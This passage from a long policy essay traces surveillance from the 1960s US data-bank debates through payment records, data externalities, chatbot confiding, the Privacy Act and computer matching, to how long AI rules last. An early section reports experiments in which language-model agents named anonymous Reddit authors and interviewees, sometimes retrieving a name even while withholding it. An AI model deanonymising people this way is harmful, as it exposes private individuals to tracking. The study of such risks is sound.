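Lermen and colleagues estimated from a set of Reddit accounts that, even if only one person in 10,000 were in the pool, the method would find 9% of those people and 90% of its matches would be right. This requires *E*, the share of people outside the pool who are wrongly matched, to be no more than about one in a million. But they tested only 5,000 people who were outside the pool. Even if the method wrongly matched none of them, *E* could still be six in 10,000, and then fewer than 2% of the matches would be right. The method is clearly effective when the investigator has good reason to think the person is in the pool, but the evidence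 that it could pick one author out of a whole population is much weaker.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested newer models on a different kind of text. They collected public information about 822 real people who had held question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, and had a language model invent an interview with each of them about using AI at work. They then removed direct identifiers and asked 15 configurations of various models to name the interviewees. The five best configurations each named 47 to 48% of them correctly. For six of the configurations, 89 to 97% of the names given with high confidence were correct. An investigator using one of those six could therefore ignore the low-confidence names and trust most of the rest.

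Wen and Li also tested the models on 1,250 real interviews, and could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%. They had no list of correct answers, so the models may have identified more people. But most of the gap between the real and invented interviews is probably because everyone in the invented ones had a public web page and had mentioned it on Reddit, while many people in the real ones may have left little online for a model to find.

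On transcripts the models could identify, instructing them to protect privacy cut the share of people they named from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already retrieved it during its search, and whoever runs the model may be able to read it there.

In both experiments, the models found people through posts, profiles and web pages that those people had mostly put online themselves. Neither experiment used government records, but an agency could apply the same methods to anonymous complaints or old case notes, and would have the advantage of files with names on them to compare these with.

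## Why did forecasters overlook data that people give willingly?

Language models can identify strangers online largely because people describe themselves in their own posts. Writers in the 1960s usually pictured an official who demanded answers and a computer that stored them permanently, and few expected surveillance to rely on information people volunteered.

### Answers the state could demand

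This picture fitted the National Data Center well. More than half the tapes on Edgar Dunn's first list came from the tax authorities, and the law required people to file tax returns and answer the census. Holt writes that four congressional hearings in 1966 and 1967 treated the state as the main threat to privacy. Gallagher told the American Bar Association in 1967 that real power might come to rest with "a few overzealous members of a bureaucratic elite".

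Holt credits Senator Long, who chaired the Senate hearings, with more foresight. Long warned that a data bank might become "a form of Frankenstein monster" if its planners ignored "individual, private interests". But he probably meant each person's interest in privacy, and reading his words as a warning about private companies takes some hindsight.

Witnesses did discuss companies, especially credit bureaus, which sell reports on how reliably people pay their debts. But credit bureaus got most of their information from lenders. As Armer told the Senate, the individual was a third party with no part in the market. Someone who based their idea of commercial surveillance on credit bureaus would still have imagined companies collecting data without people's knowledge.

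Forecasters also overlooked data that people give willingly because households had no terminals in 1966, and ordinary people had few ways to give a computer information except by filling in a form. This excuses much of the oversight, but not the conclusion that people would be safe as long as nobody could force them to answer.

### Cards and cash

The credit card was an exception, because its users created a record every time they bought something. Armer built his Senate testimony of 6 February 1968 around it, speaking for himself and not for RAND. He asked what would happen to privacy if electronic payments replaced most cash and checks, and named four features of a payment system that would matter:

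- the share of payments it records
- how much detail about each payment reaches a computer
- how far it centralises the information
- how quickly the information arrives, since knowledge of where somebody is soon goes out of date

In Armer's account, people use such a system willingly. Banks wanted it because processing checks was expensive. Customers liked cards because they could carry less cash, do less paperwork and pay later, and shops liked them because credit increases sales. One banker he quoted thought society was pushing the computer in this direction, not the other way round.

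A member of the subcommittee's staff suggested that people's privacy might be safer if they could choose whether to use the system. Armer replied that the option of paying cash would help only if people used it often. He gave the example of a man who always pays electronically and then buys his wife's birthday present with cash. The unusual payment stands out on the monthly statement, and she wonders what he is up to.

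Suppose one buyer in 1,000 has something to hide and always pays cash. If half of the other buyers also use cash, only 0.2% of cash purchases conceal anything, so an investigator learns very little from seeing one. If only one in a hundred of the others uses cash, the figure is 9%. Paying cash is then much more suspicious, even though the buyer with the secret has done nothing differently, because other people have switched to cards for their own convenience.

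### Advice for the KGB

Armer returned to the subject in testimony to two Senate subcommittees in June 1975, and the magazine Computers and People (1975) published a version that September. He described a meeting in October 1971 at Georgetown University's Center for Strategic and International Studies, where experts in computing, communications and surveillance imagined they were advising the head of the KGB, the Soviet secret police. Their task was to design a system for watching everyone in the Soviet Union without being too obtrusive.

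The group chose electronic funds transfer. A terminal in a shop would read the customer's card and contact the bank, whose computer would check the account and move the money. The system would do the country's financial accounting and supply the statistics its planners needed. It would also record where people were whenever they paid for something. Armer reported that the group thought "you couldn't do much better" for unobtrusive surveillance.

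This is an anecdote about two days' work, and a different group might have chosen the telephone network. The instructions also strongly influenced the answer, since a system can go unnoticed only if people already have a reason to use it. But most writers who worried about data banks had not asked what unobtrusive surveillance would look like.

Armer said he was not concerned about bankers invading his privacy, but feared that operators of the system "may be unable to resist pressures from government". Companies that approved card payments and checks could already flag an account so that the police would learn where a customer was at the moment of purchase. Check-approval companies were especially vulnerable to pressure because they relied on the police for information about forgers. Armer had no doubt that such abuse had already happened, but he gave no example.

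The blog post *surveillance capitalism and cashless society* (2024) accepts that Armer was mainly concerned about the state, but extends his warning to the power of large financial and technology companies. This concern may be reasonable, but Armer himself forecast that companies would collect the data for ordinary commercial reasons and the state would use it later.

A few others noticed the same route. In February 1977, *Technology Review* warned that electronic payment records might tempt government to gather information on people's habits and finances (reprinted in MIT Technology Review's *40 years ago electronic money is too easy*). A New Zealand newspaper had already reported a case in 1971. According to *Threats to Privacy Computer Data Banks Will Collect and Store Dossiers*, an American airline had been asked to supply a government computer with details of where its passengers travelled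 and with whom.

### Small benefits and default settings

People may give data away because the benefit is immediate and the harm is distant. Suppose a shop offers a customer $5 off in return for their purchase history, and sharing it carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10,000 loss years later. The expected loss is $10, so the customer would accept only if they gave future losses less than half the weight of present ones. In practice, the customer can see the $5 but can't estimate the risk. The harm may also come from many disclosures combined, so no single decision looks important.

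Default settings work on an even smaller scale. If a service records everything unless the user objects, it collects data from everybody who doesn't look for the setting that turns recording off. Finding it might take only two minutes, but the benefit of finding it on any one day may not justify even that effort.

Many services are free and make money from what they learn about users. A customer can easily compare subscriptions at $10 and $15 a month, but can't easily compare two free services that collect different amounts of data, because neither company puts a price on the data.

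In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) studied choices of this kind through a field experiment first reported in 2017. The experiment used the launch of a digital wallet, a program for holding and spending digital currency, among thousands of MIT students. The students said they cared about privacy, but they gave up private data quite easily for convenience or a small incentive. One such incentive sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy.

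The researchers also showed the wallets in random order, so differences between the students cannot explain the effect that order had on their choices. It changed which wallet students adopted, often against their stated preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information also made students more willing to give up data, while more information about the privacy trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to what they said they wanted. Athey and colleagues concluded that "notice and choice", the practice of telling people about data collection and letting them decide, is unlikely to protect them.

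MIT students are not typical consumers, and someone who is careless with a digital wallet may be more careful with medical records. But the students probably understand technology better than most people, so ordinary users are unlikely to have made much better use of the extra information.

### When someone else has already told

People who sell their data cheaply may still value their privacy. *Too Much Data*, by Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, explains that one person's data usually reveals something about other people too. Those people then have less privacy left to protect, so they may accept a lower price for their own data.

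Suppose B values keeping a secret at 10. A, who resembles B or knows B well, sells data that reveals part of the secret, worth 8 of that 10. B can now protect only the remaining 2, and will sell for 2. Someone who saw only the sale would conclude that B values privacy at 2, but B has lost privacy worth 10 and received 2. Refusing to sell would not have helped much, because B would still have lost the 8 and received nothing.

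In the model, a platform tries to estimate some fact about each user. The leaked information about user *i*, written *I*, is the amount by which the available data reduces the platform's average squared error. If *v* is the value the user puts on each unit of privacy, the lowest price at which the user will sell is:

*p* = *v* × (*I* if the user shares − *I* if the user does not)

Only the additional leak affects the price. Acemoglu and colleagues work out a case with two users who have the same *v* and whose characteristics have a correlation of *ρ*. When both sell, each receives:

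*p* = *v*(2 − *ρ*²)² / (2(4 − *ρ*²))

If the users are unrelated, *ρ* is 0 and each receives 0.5*v*. If *ρ* is 0.9, each receives about 0.22*v*. The platform then pays 0.44*v* for both users' data, which is less than the 0.5*v* it would pay to buy from only one of them. At this correlation, both users sell even if they value their privacy at up to 2.8 times what the information is worth to the platform. They would be better off if neither sold, but each sells cheaply because the other is selling.

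Competition between platforms does not necessarily solve the problem and can make it worse. One remedy Acemoglu and colleagues suggest is an intermediary that would remove whatever a person's data reveals about others before passing the data on, though they don't claim to have a system ready for use.

The model does not measure how large these effects are in real markets. It also assumes that users understand what others have revealed about them, which few people do. And leaks can be useful, as when one patient's records help doctors treat another. But the argument requires only that some people who value privacy highly resemble, or know, people who don't.

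When one person agrees to share data, they can also reveal information about many others. VoxEU's *Can we have too much data*, a summary by the same researchers, describes a well-known case in which about 270,000 Facebook users installed a personality app. Through them, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was able to infer detailed information about more than 50 million people, roughly 185 for each person who installed the app.

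This partly explains the MIT results too. A student who thinks companies already know nearly everything has little reason to turn down a small incentive. That belief explains the effect of wallet order less well, unless students thought the privacy differences between the wallets hardly mattered. Inattention probably explains more of that effect.

### What people tell chatbots

In 1968, *Look* magazine warned readers about their secrets, including whether they were seeing a psychiatrist. Many people now choose to discuss such things with a computer. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* reports that 19.2% of American adolescents in a national study used chatbots when they felt sad, nervous or stressed, and that most of these users did not tell their parents.

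Other surveys in 2026 found that confiding in chatbots was common, especially among the young. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, ran a survey in 11 countries. More than a third of its young respondents said they had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, 2026, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*).

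Figures for American adults are lower. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 49% used chatbots, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for company. Among adults under 30, 20% used them for support or advice. The 33% and the 4% aren't directly comparable, because the surveys covered different ages and countries, and "companion" can mean anything from a daily confidant to an experiment one afternoon. But even the lower figures mean that many people are volunteering things they have never been asked in a census.

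Judged by Armer's four features, chatbots resemble electronic payments in speed and in how much of the activity a company can record, but a conversation contains far more detail. A payment record might show that somebody visited a clinic, while a conversation might reveal why they went, what they are afraid of and whom they haven't told. It may also describe other people. Someone who asks for advice about a sister's drinking discloses the sister's problem without her agreement, much as A's sale exposed B's secret.

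Memory features add to what a company holds about each user. A language model does not by itself retain a conversation after it ends, so the service saves notes or old messages and adds the relevant ones to the text the model processes when the user asks a new question. The user immediately gets better advice without having to explain everything again. The company's record grows with use, and the user has a reason not to switch to a competitor that would have to start from nothing. This record can come closer to the life history that newspapers imagined in 1966 than anything in the SAVE system does.

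Advertising gives companies a reason to analyse these conversations as well as keep them. Meta began using people's exchanges with its AI assistant to choose advertisements in December 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT early in 2026. The company can match advertisements to people without showing advertisers the conversations. But if it shows an advertisement only to people who have discussed their debts, the advertiser still learns something about everybody who clicks on it.

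Courts can demand the records too. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. That duty ended in September, but the judge later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The newspaper was looking for copies of its articles, not users' secrets. The users were third parties to the dispute, like the people in a credit bureau's files, and the setting for deleting conversations did not work as they expected.

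### From a company's files to political power

A company that knows a great deal about its users does not necessarily have political power over them. It may use the data only to sell advertisements or improve its product. The data gives political power only to someone who uses it to influence people's political behaviour or to punish them, and this is often not the company that collected it.

A government can buy the data. In 2023 the American intelligence agencies released a report acknowledging that they buy personal information on the commercial market. Buying appeals to officials because they don't have to compel anyone and a judge may never hear of it. But they need a willing seller, and a chatbot company that sold conversations could lose customers if they found out.

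A subpoena or warrant can force an unwilling company to hand over data. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), a year after Armer's second warning, the Supreme Court held that a customer had no constitutional right to stop the government from obtaining his bank records, partly because he had given the information to the bank voluntarily. Congress added some protection by statute in 1978, but the case shows that people can lose protection for data by giving it to a company for convenience. Legal demands usually concern particular people or disputes, however, so they are a slow way to watch a whole population.

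Companies can also cooperate with governments, as the check-approval companies did with the police. A company may do so because it agrees with the purpose, wants contracts or fears retaliation. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the department could use Claude, not about users' conversations, but it shows how much a company can lose by refusing a government's terms. If a company agrees, its records can reach agencies that can already combine them with their own files.

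The remaining route is a breach, in which somebody takes the data or an employee gives it away. Armer told the Senate about an acquaintance who asked an airline employee about a friend. The employee typed in the friend's name and handed over his complete itinerary, apparently to be helpful. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the airlines, said each company could decide whether to release such information. Not keeping the data is the only sure protection against a breach, since a breach requires neither a buyer nor a court order.

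A company could also use its data for political purposes, or let a customer do so. VoxEU reports that Cambridge Analytica used what it had inferred about people to design personalised political advertising, including for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. But the fact that it acquired data on 50 million people does not show how many of them changed their vote.

### How voluntary is it?

People can face considerable pressure to disclose things even when no law compels them. Holt argues that companies' terms of service force users to accept violations of their rights in exchange for access. A student can refuse to join the platform where classmates organise everything, but will then miss what they organise. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this point in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It declined to apply the reasoning of the bank case to months of location records from a mobile phone,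 partly because people can hardly take part in modern life without carrying one.

People may also disclose things because they have given up. B's decision to sell for 2 is rational resignation, because most of the secret is already out and B might as well take the money. This undermines the defence that users' behaviour shows they are content. It also means we can't use a survey of what people disclose to work out how much they would disclose if others had kept quiet.

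But resignation can't be the whole explanation. Customers took up credit cards in the 1960s because cards were useful, even though cash was still accepted everywhere. Gault reports that about 93% of the young people in Gallup's survey had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those who confided in AI probably could have talked to somebody else. A chatbot is available at three in the morning and doesn't pass conversations on to anyone at school. Privacy may have been part of the attraction for the adolescents who kept their conversations from their parents. They wanted privacy from people they knew, and may have accepted a company storing their conversations in return. The husband with the birthday present in Armer's example also wanted privacy from someone he knew, his wife, rather than from the police.

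Whether people are choosing to share their data or have given up on protecting it should depend partly on what they do when a more private option costs nothing extra. The MIT students had several wallets to choose from, but the order of the list could lead them away from what they said they wanted, so it is hard to call their choices either forced or fully considered. In such cases the company that sets the default or arranges the list makes part of the decision, and changing the default would probably protect more people than giving them another notice.

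## What became of the 1960s and 1970s victories over data banks?

In the spring of 1968 the Bureau of the Budget told Cornelius Gallagher that it had other priorities and doubted it would soon finish its plan for a National Data Center. Gallagher said he was "frankly delighted". The Bureau had drafted a bill to create the center, but nobody introduced it in Congress. By 1970, as Kraus recounts, officials had stopped working on the plan, and the government never built the center the economists had proposed.

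Gallagher did not make the settlement assumption, which here would have meant concluding that the government had also given up collecting and joining personal records. In 1970 he complained that officials had gone ahead with "many slightly less ambitious versions" of the data bank he had stopped.

### What carried on

The Army kept a data bank on political protest. Its agents had taken notes, recordings and photographs of dissenters in churches, classrooms and public meetings. According to Senator Sam Ervin's summary, reproduced in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974), the Army then used at least four computers to sort these people by their beliefs, memberships or place of residence, and circulated blacklists to other agencies. He said some entries included a psychiatric diagnosis. This was much closer to a system of dossiers than anything in the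 economists' plans for a data center, and blocking that center did not prevent it.

Ervin's subcommittee spent four years surveying federal files and found 858 data banks holding more than 1.25 billion records on individuals, although some agencies never replied. An earlier Senate survey had found over three billion records. The two surveys presumably counted different things, so comparing them can't tell us whether the files grew. The 1974 report is better evidence of growth, since it described a "proliferation" of federal data banks and more swapping of data between agencies.

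The Census Bureau also matched records for statistical purposes, and told officials that it already did much of what the Kaysen task force wanted. Between 1967 and 1973 it set up a formal programme with the states to estimate local populations by combining census results with administrative records. It matched samples of census records to tax and Medicare files to check their accuracy. In 1982 it took data on small businesses from existing records instead of mailing four million questionnaires, saving nearly $70 million.

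None of this broke a promise to Gallagher. His subcommittee had objected to a center that might expose individuals, and it had never asked the government to stop producing statistics. But agencies kept developing record linkage, and starting with Project Match in 1977, they used it to act against particular people as well as to produce statistics.

### The Privacy Act of 1974

In 1973 an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed a code of fair information practice. Organisations could not keep secret systems of personal records. People could find out what a record said about them, correct it, and stop anyone from using information for a new purpose without their consent. Organisations would have to make sure their data were reliable and guard against misuse. The committee wanted Congress to apply this code to every automated system of personal data, public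 or private, with civil and criminal penalties for violations. If Congress had enacted the rule on new purposes as written, the department could not have run Project Match without the consent of the employees and welfare recipients.

The Senate began with a bill almost as broad, which covered companies as well as governments and created a board that could order violators to stop. Businesses objected to the cost, and the Committee on Government Operations decided that it had too little evidence to justify either provision. It kept a five-member commission that could subpoena records, investigate complaints and examine new data banks before agencies built them. The committee argued that Congress could not follow every data bank itself, so there was "an urgent need for a permanent staff of experts".

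According to the Justice Department's *Legislative History*, committee staff from both chambers wrote the final version of the Privacy Act of 1974 without the usual conference report. The House bill had no commission, but the final law created one with seven members to study privacy for two years and then close. The law also took the "routine use" exception from the House bill. Agencies had to publish each routine use in advance, and the negotiators hoped this would make them think carefully about whether the use was compatible with the original purpose. But each agency decided that for itself, and a person who disagreed had to sue.

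In *The Privacy Act of 1974* (1977), the temporary Privacy Protection Study Commission called the Act a large step forward but reported that agencies applied the compatibility test "loosely and exclusively from the agency's point of view". It also found that most of the Act's protections applied only to records that an agency looked up by a person's name, number or other identifier. A computer search for everybody with certain characteristics might therefore fall outside the Act, and the commission expected such searches to become more common.

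The commission wanted an independent body to take over, partly because it thought agencies alone should not decide whether a record system should exist. The commission then closed on schedule. Members of Congress introduced some 200 bills based on its work, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). However, a major bill on medical and insurance records failed in the last days of the Congress that ended in January 1981, and the strong opposition discouraged further attempts for several years.

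### Regulating matches

In 1979 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which had replaced the Bureau of the Budget, issued guidelines on computer matching that told agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of each programme and report to Congress. In 1982 OMB replaced those reports with a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily gazette. Ortiz (2022), in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, quotes a House committee as saying in 1988 that it knew of no match that the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure had prevented.

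Congress responded with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which regulated matches begun without suspicion of the people involved, rather than banning them. Agencies now needed a written agreement stating the purpose of the match, the records involved and the expected savings. Before cutting off someone's benefits, an official had to check the result independently and give the person at least 30 days to contest it. These were valuable protections for people whom a computer had wrongly flagged, and a complete ban would also have protected people who were cheating.

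The law left agencies plenty of room, though. If an agency's data integrity board refused a match, the director of OMB could overrule it. Congress exempted matches for statistics, tax administration and investigations of named suspects. The passage about a "national data bank" prevented officials from citing the 1988 law as permission to create one, but it did not forbid them to create one under another law.

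In 1993 GAO found that the law had made little difference to the quality of agencies' decisions about matching. But the law may have deterred agencies from proposing some matches to their boards. In 2014 officials from four agencies' inspector general offices told GAO that the long approval process discouraged them from matching. In 2016 Congress exempted inspectors general from the requirements.

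### How a victory wears away

A government plan that has been blocked can return later in another form. Critics of FEDNET, a computer network planned in the 1970s and then cancelled, saw it as a revival of the earlier data center proposal, and Gerald Ford, then vice-president, wanted a "privacy impact statement" before anyone built it. In 2010 OMB told agencies to consolidate their computing centers, whose number had risen from 432 in 1998 to 1,100 in 2009. OMB was worried about cost and energy, and Kraus notes that privacy was a smaller concern than it had been in the 1970s. Consolidating computers does not necessarily combine the records on them, but the same was true of FEDNET.

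Officials can also leave a rule in place and widen its exceptions. Do Not Pay is a Treasury service that agencies use to check whether people are eligible for a payment. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Waiver of Computer Matching Agreements for Do Not Pay* (2025) exempts qualifying programmes from matching agreements until September 2029. Treasury says that other data-sharing agreements will preserve the safeguards. But agencies had to send matching agreements to Congress and give the public copies on request, and Treasury does not promise this for the replacements in its notice. Under the waiver, officials must still check a match before acting on it.

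Private suppliers may be outside the rule. The Senate's version of the 1988 law covered matches with private organisations, but the House removed them. Federal law enforcement agencies have since bought personal data from LexisNexis, a data company, and a House committee held hearings on the practice in 2022. This gap has existed from the beginning. In 1974 the five largest credit-reporting companies already had files on 54 million people. If companies come to hold more of the data that agencies want, the rule can lose much of its effect without being amended.

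Enforcement can lapse with little public debate. In the 1990s, Congress ended the regular reports on matching programmes as part of a general effort to reduce paperwork. Ortiz found that nobody kept an accessible list of the programmes in operation, so even counting them was difficult. In October 2022, the Department of Education's website listed one programme, although the department had announced another due to run until March 2023.

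Finally, a crisis may reopen a question that seemed settled. Ozer (2025), in *Putting People Power into US Privacy Law*, argues that the attacks of September 11, 2001 derailed efforts to strengthen privacy law and undermined existing limits on foreign-intelligence surveillance. But opponents of surveillance can still win during a crisis. In 2002 the Justice Department proposed Operation TIPS, a national system for workers in certain industries to report suspicious activity. Congress banned it that November in the law that created the Department of Homeland Security.

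### How long might a rule last?

Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that somebody reverses a given rule. The chance that it survives for *t* years is then:

*S*(*t*) = 0.95^*t*

If, for illustration, a rule had a 5% chance of being lost each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 21% chance of lasting thirty. About half of such rules would be gone within fourteen years. A rule that is fairly safe in any one year can therefore be unlikely to last the length of a career.

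The calculation assumes that every rule has the same risk and that the risk never changes. In practice some rules are much better protected than others. Suppose half of them have a yearly risk of 1% and the other half 9%, so that the average starts at 5%:

| Yearly risk of reversal | Still in force after 10 years | Still in force after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every rule | 60% | 21% |
| 1% for half, 9% for half | 65% | 40% |

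Nearly twice as many rules now last thirty years. More than nine in ten of these survivors are the well-protected kind, so the survivors' average risk in the following year is only about 1.6%. We should therefore expect an old rule to be safer than a new one, unless it has recently lost its protection.

Reversals may also happen together. If the 5% is the yearly chance of a crisis that ends every privacy rule at once, the average survival rate is the same, but having ten rules is no safer than having one.

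A rule can also weaken without being repealed, and a count of repeals would miss this. The Privacy Act is more than fifty years old and counts as having survived. It still has some force. In June 2026 a judge set aside the SAVE overhaul and found that it violated the Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Voter Info Centralization Blocked as Privacy Breach* (2026), although the courts have not finally decided the case. But if 5% of the activity a rule still covered moved outside it each year, after thirty years the rule would cover only 21% of what it once did, even if nobody had repealed it.

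### Census confidentiality

Some victories have lasted much better. American law forbids the Census Bureau to release answers that identify a person or business, or to let others use them for anything except statistics. In 1968 Herman Miller, the chief of the Bureau's population division, pointed out that there had never been a scandal over the misuse of census records. This was true partly because the public did not know that Congress had suspended the confidentiality rule during the Second World War and that in 1943 the Bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

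The wartime power lapsed in 1947, and census confidentiality was better protected afterwards. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand copies of census forms that companies had kept in their own files. Companies did not want their answers used against them, and the Census Bureau needed companies to keep answering. Congress protected the copies the following year. In 1982 the Court refused to give local governments the Bureau's address lists. The confidentiality rule also remained in force after September 11, and in 2010 the Justice Department accepted that the Patriot Act, the main surveillance law passed after the attacks, had not overridden it.

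The Census Bureau had its own strong reason to defend the confidentiality rule, because people who distrust the bureau may lie or refuse to answer. Its director wrote in 1957 that if disclosure lowered the quality of the statistics, researchers would suffer more than anyone. Confidentiality therefore had support even among the people who most wanted more data.

### Germany's 1983 ruling

West Germany planned a census for April 1983 under a law that let officials use the answers to correct local population registers. Hundreds of local groups called for a boycott. The Federal Constitutional Court halted the census, and on 15 December it struck down parts of the law, including the provision for comparing answers with the registers.

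The court derived from the constitution a right to "informational self-determination", which in principle lets people decide who uses their personal data and for what. The state can restrict this right only through a clear law that serves an important public interest, goes no further than necessary and includes safeguards. The judges reasoned that no piece of data is trivial, because computers can combine it with other data. This reasoning was a much better basis for a lasting rule than objecting to a particular building, because it applied wherever officials stored the data.

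Opponents delayed and changed the German census but didn't stop it, and the government held it in 1987 under a revised law. German authorities also kept trying to link records. After September 11, police searched data on millions of people for possible terrorists, and in 2006 the court ruled that they could do this only in response to a concrete danger. In 2023 the court relied on the same right to rule against two states' laws on police software that analyses data from many sources. The 1983 ruling has lasted because people could go back to the court each time the authorities found a new way to link records.

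### What protected these rules

In both countries a court could enforce the rule, a permanent agency had reason to defend it, and an organised group would notice if it weakened. Germany had data protection commissioners as well as the boycott movement. Courts could enforce the Privacy Act only when somebody sued, and people often had no idea that an agency had shared their records. A permanent commission might have made up for some of this, so its removal from the Senate bill probably mattered more than any single exception.

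Two successes are too few to prove that these protections were the cause, especially since we picked both because they lasted. California's voters added a right to privacy to their state constitution in 1972, covering both government and business. Ozer calls it the last truly comprehensive privacy law passed in the United States. It has lasted for over fifty years, but by her account government and business surveillance has grown enormously in that time, so a rule can last without achieving much.

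A victory can also last because few people want to reverse it. Under Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H.W. Bush and Clinton, officials or members of Congress proposed reorganising or merging the government's statistical agencies, and none of the main plans succeeded. Privacy was not always the obstacle, since the Bush administration's working group concluded that merging the agencies would save very little money. The failure to create a single statistical agency is therefore weak evidence that the campaign of 1966 had a lasting influence.

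### Is a delay worth having?

Gallagher could reply that a temporary victory was enough. If a data bank would do harm every year, delaying it by ten years prevents ten years of harm, even if somebody builds it afterwards. The delay also loses ten years of whatever good the data bank would have done, which Kaysen thought was considerable. But the delay has a further benefit if people use the time to write better rules.

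In 1974 Alan Westin gave the Senate a good reason to write privacy protections early. He warned that agencies were about to build large computer systems for welfare, health insurance and criminal records, and that changing these systems later would be extremely expensive. The public might then have to choose between interrupting vital services and going without protection. By this argument, postponing the national data center in 1968 helped because it kept the government from building one before the Privacy Act existed. If the center had opened in 1967 with thousands of tapes of tax records, its managers would have had a strong case for leaving it as it was.

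However, the postponement held back only one project, and the Army went ahead with its own. The Bureau of the Budget soon dropped its plan, so it did not use the delay to work out the technical protections that Gallagher's subcommittee had asked for.

Delay can also help the builders of data banks. In 1974 the Senate committee decided to study private data banks before regulating them, so companies could go on building them. The study commission reported three years later, as Congress had asked. In late 2025 Ozer wrote that the United States still had no comprehensive federal privacy law.

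## How long have AI rules and commitments lasted?

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later. Officials stopped enforcing a US rule on exporting AI chips before most of it applied. Listing only failures like these would make any subject look unstable, so the table also includes rules that survived or grew stronger. It includes two victories for opponents of regulation as well, because a veto can also be temporary.

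| Measure | Date | Outcome by late 2026 | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | Oct 2023 | Repealed Jan 2025; partly replaced by a voluntary scheme in 2026 | Executive orders |
| US rule on exporting AI chips | Jan 2025 | Unenforced from May 2025; mostly repealed and replaced Nov 2026 | Press release, then a new rule |
| EU bans and duties for general-purpose models | Aug 2024 | Kept; two bans added | Amending law |
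| EU duties for high-risk systems | Aug 2024 | Delayed by 12 or 16 months, and slightly narrowed | Amending law |
| Veto of California's SB 1047 | Sept 2024 | Followed a year later by a narrower law, SB 53 | New law |
| California's SB 53 | Sept 2025 | Kept; took effect Jan 2026 | None |
| Plan to block state AI laws | Mid-2025 | Defeated July 2025; revived in another form Dec 2025 | Senate vote, then executive order |
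| Boston's ban on face recognition | June 2020 | Kept | None |
| New Orleans' ban on face recognition | Dec 2020 | Narrowed July 2022 | Council vote |
| Anthropic's promise to pause training | Sept 2023 | Replaced by a looser policy Feb 2026 | Company decision |
| Companies' promise in Seoul to publish safety policies | May 2024 | Kept by most signatories | None |

### The 2023 executive order

Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. It depended on presidential authority, so another president could revoke it by signing a new order. Trump did so in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), published in the Federal Register. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation immediately stopped work on the main safety and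 transparency requirements.

Some actions officials had taken under the order took longer to undo. Three days after revoking it, Trump told his advisers to look for earlier actions that conflicted with his new policy, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*. The US AI Safety Institute, which tested models for the government, had a separate legal basis, as The Conference Board, a business research group, pointed out. The Commerce Department kept the institute but renamed it.

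The government took up testing again on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an order asking developers to give it up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that officials have no authority to block a launch. Officials finished the details in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published them.

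The new scheme is legally much weaker than Biden's, but it is more ambitious in one respect, because Trump asked for early access to the models whereas Biden had asked for the results of developers' own tests. Washington's apparent loss of interest in testing AI in January 2025 lasted no more than seventeen months.

### The chip export rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips and the weights of some closed models. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told staff not to enforce the rule and would replace it.

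Officials never took the legal steps needed to repeal the rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, the congressional auditor, to look into this. Its May 2026 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, found that the rule "remains legally in effect". It also found that the department's blanket refusal to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the unenforced rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case.

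Export policy both loosened and tightened in 2026. In January the department began to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. One of the conditions in the Federal Register text was that China and Macau together could receive no more than half as many of a given product as American customers. In March the department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). On 31 May it tightened its position by stating that sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China needed a licence. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours stronger controls, took this as an admission that the department had previously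 failed to regulate such sales.

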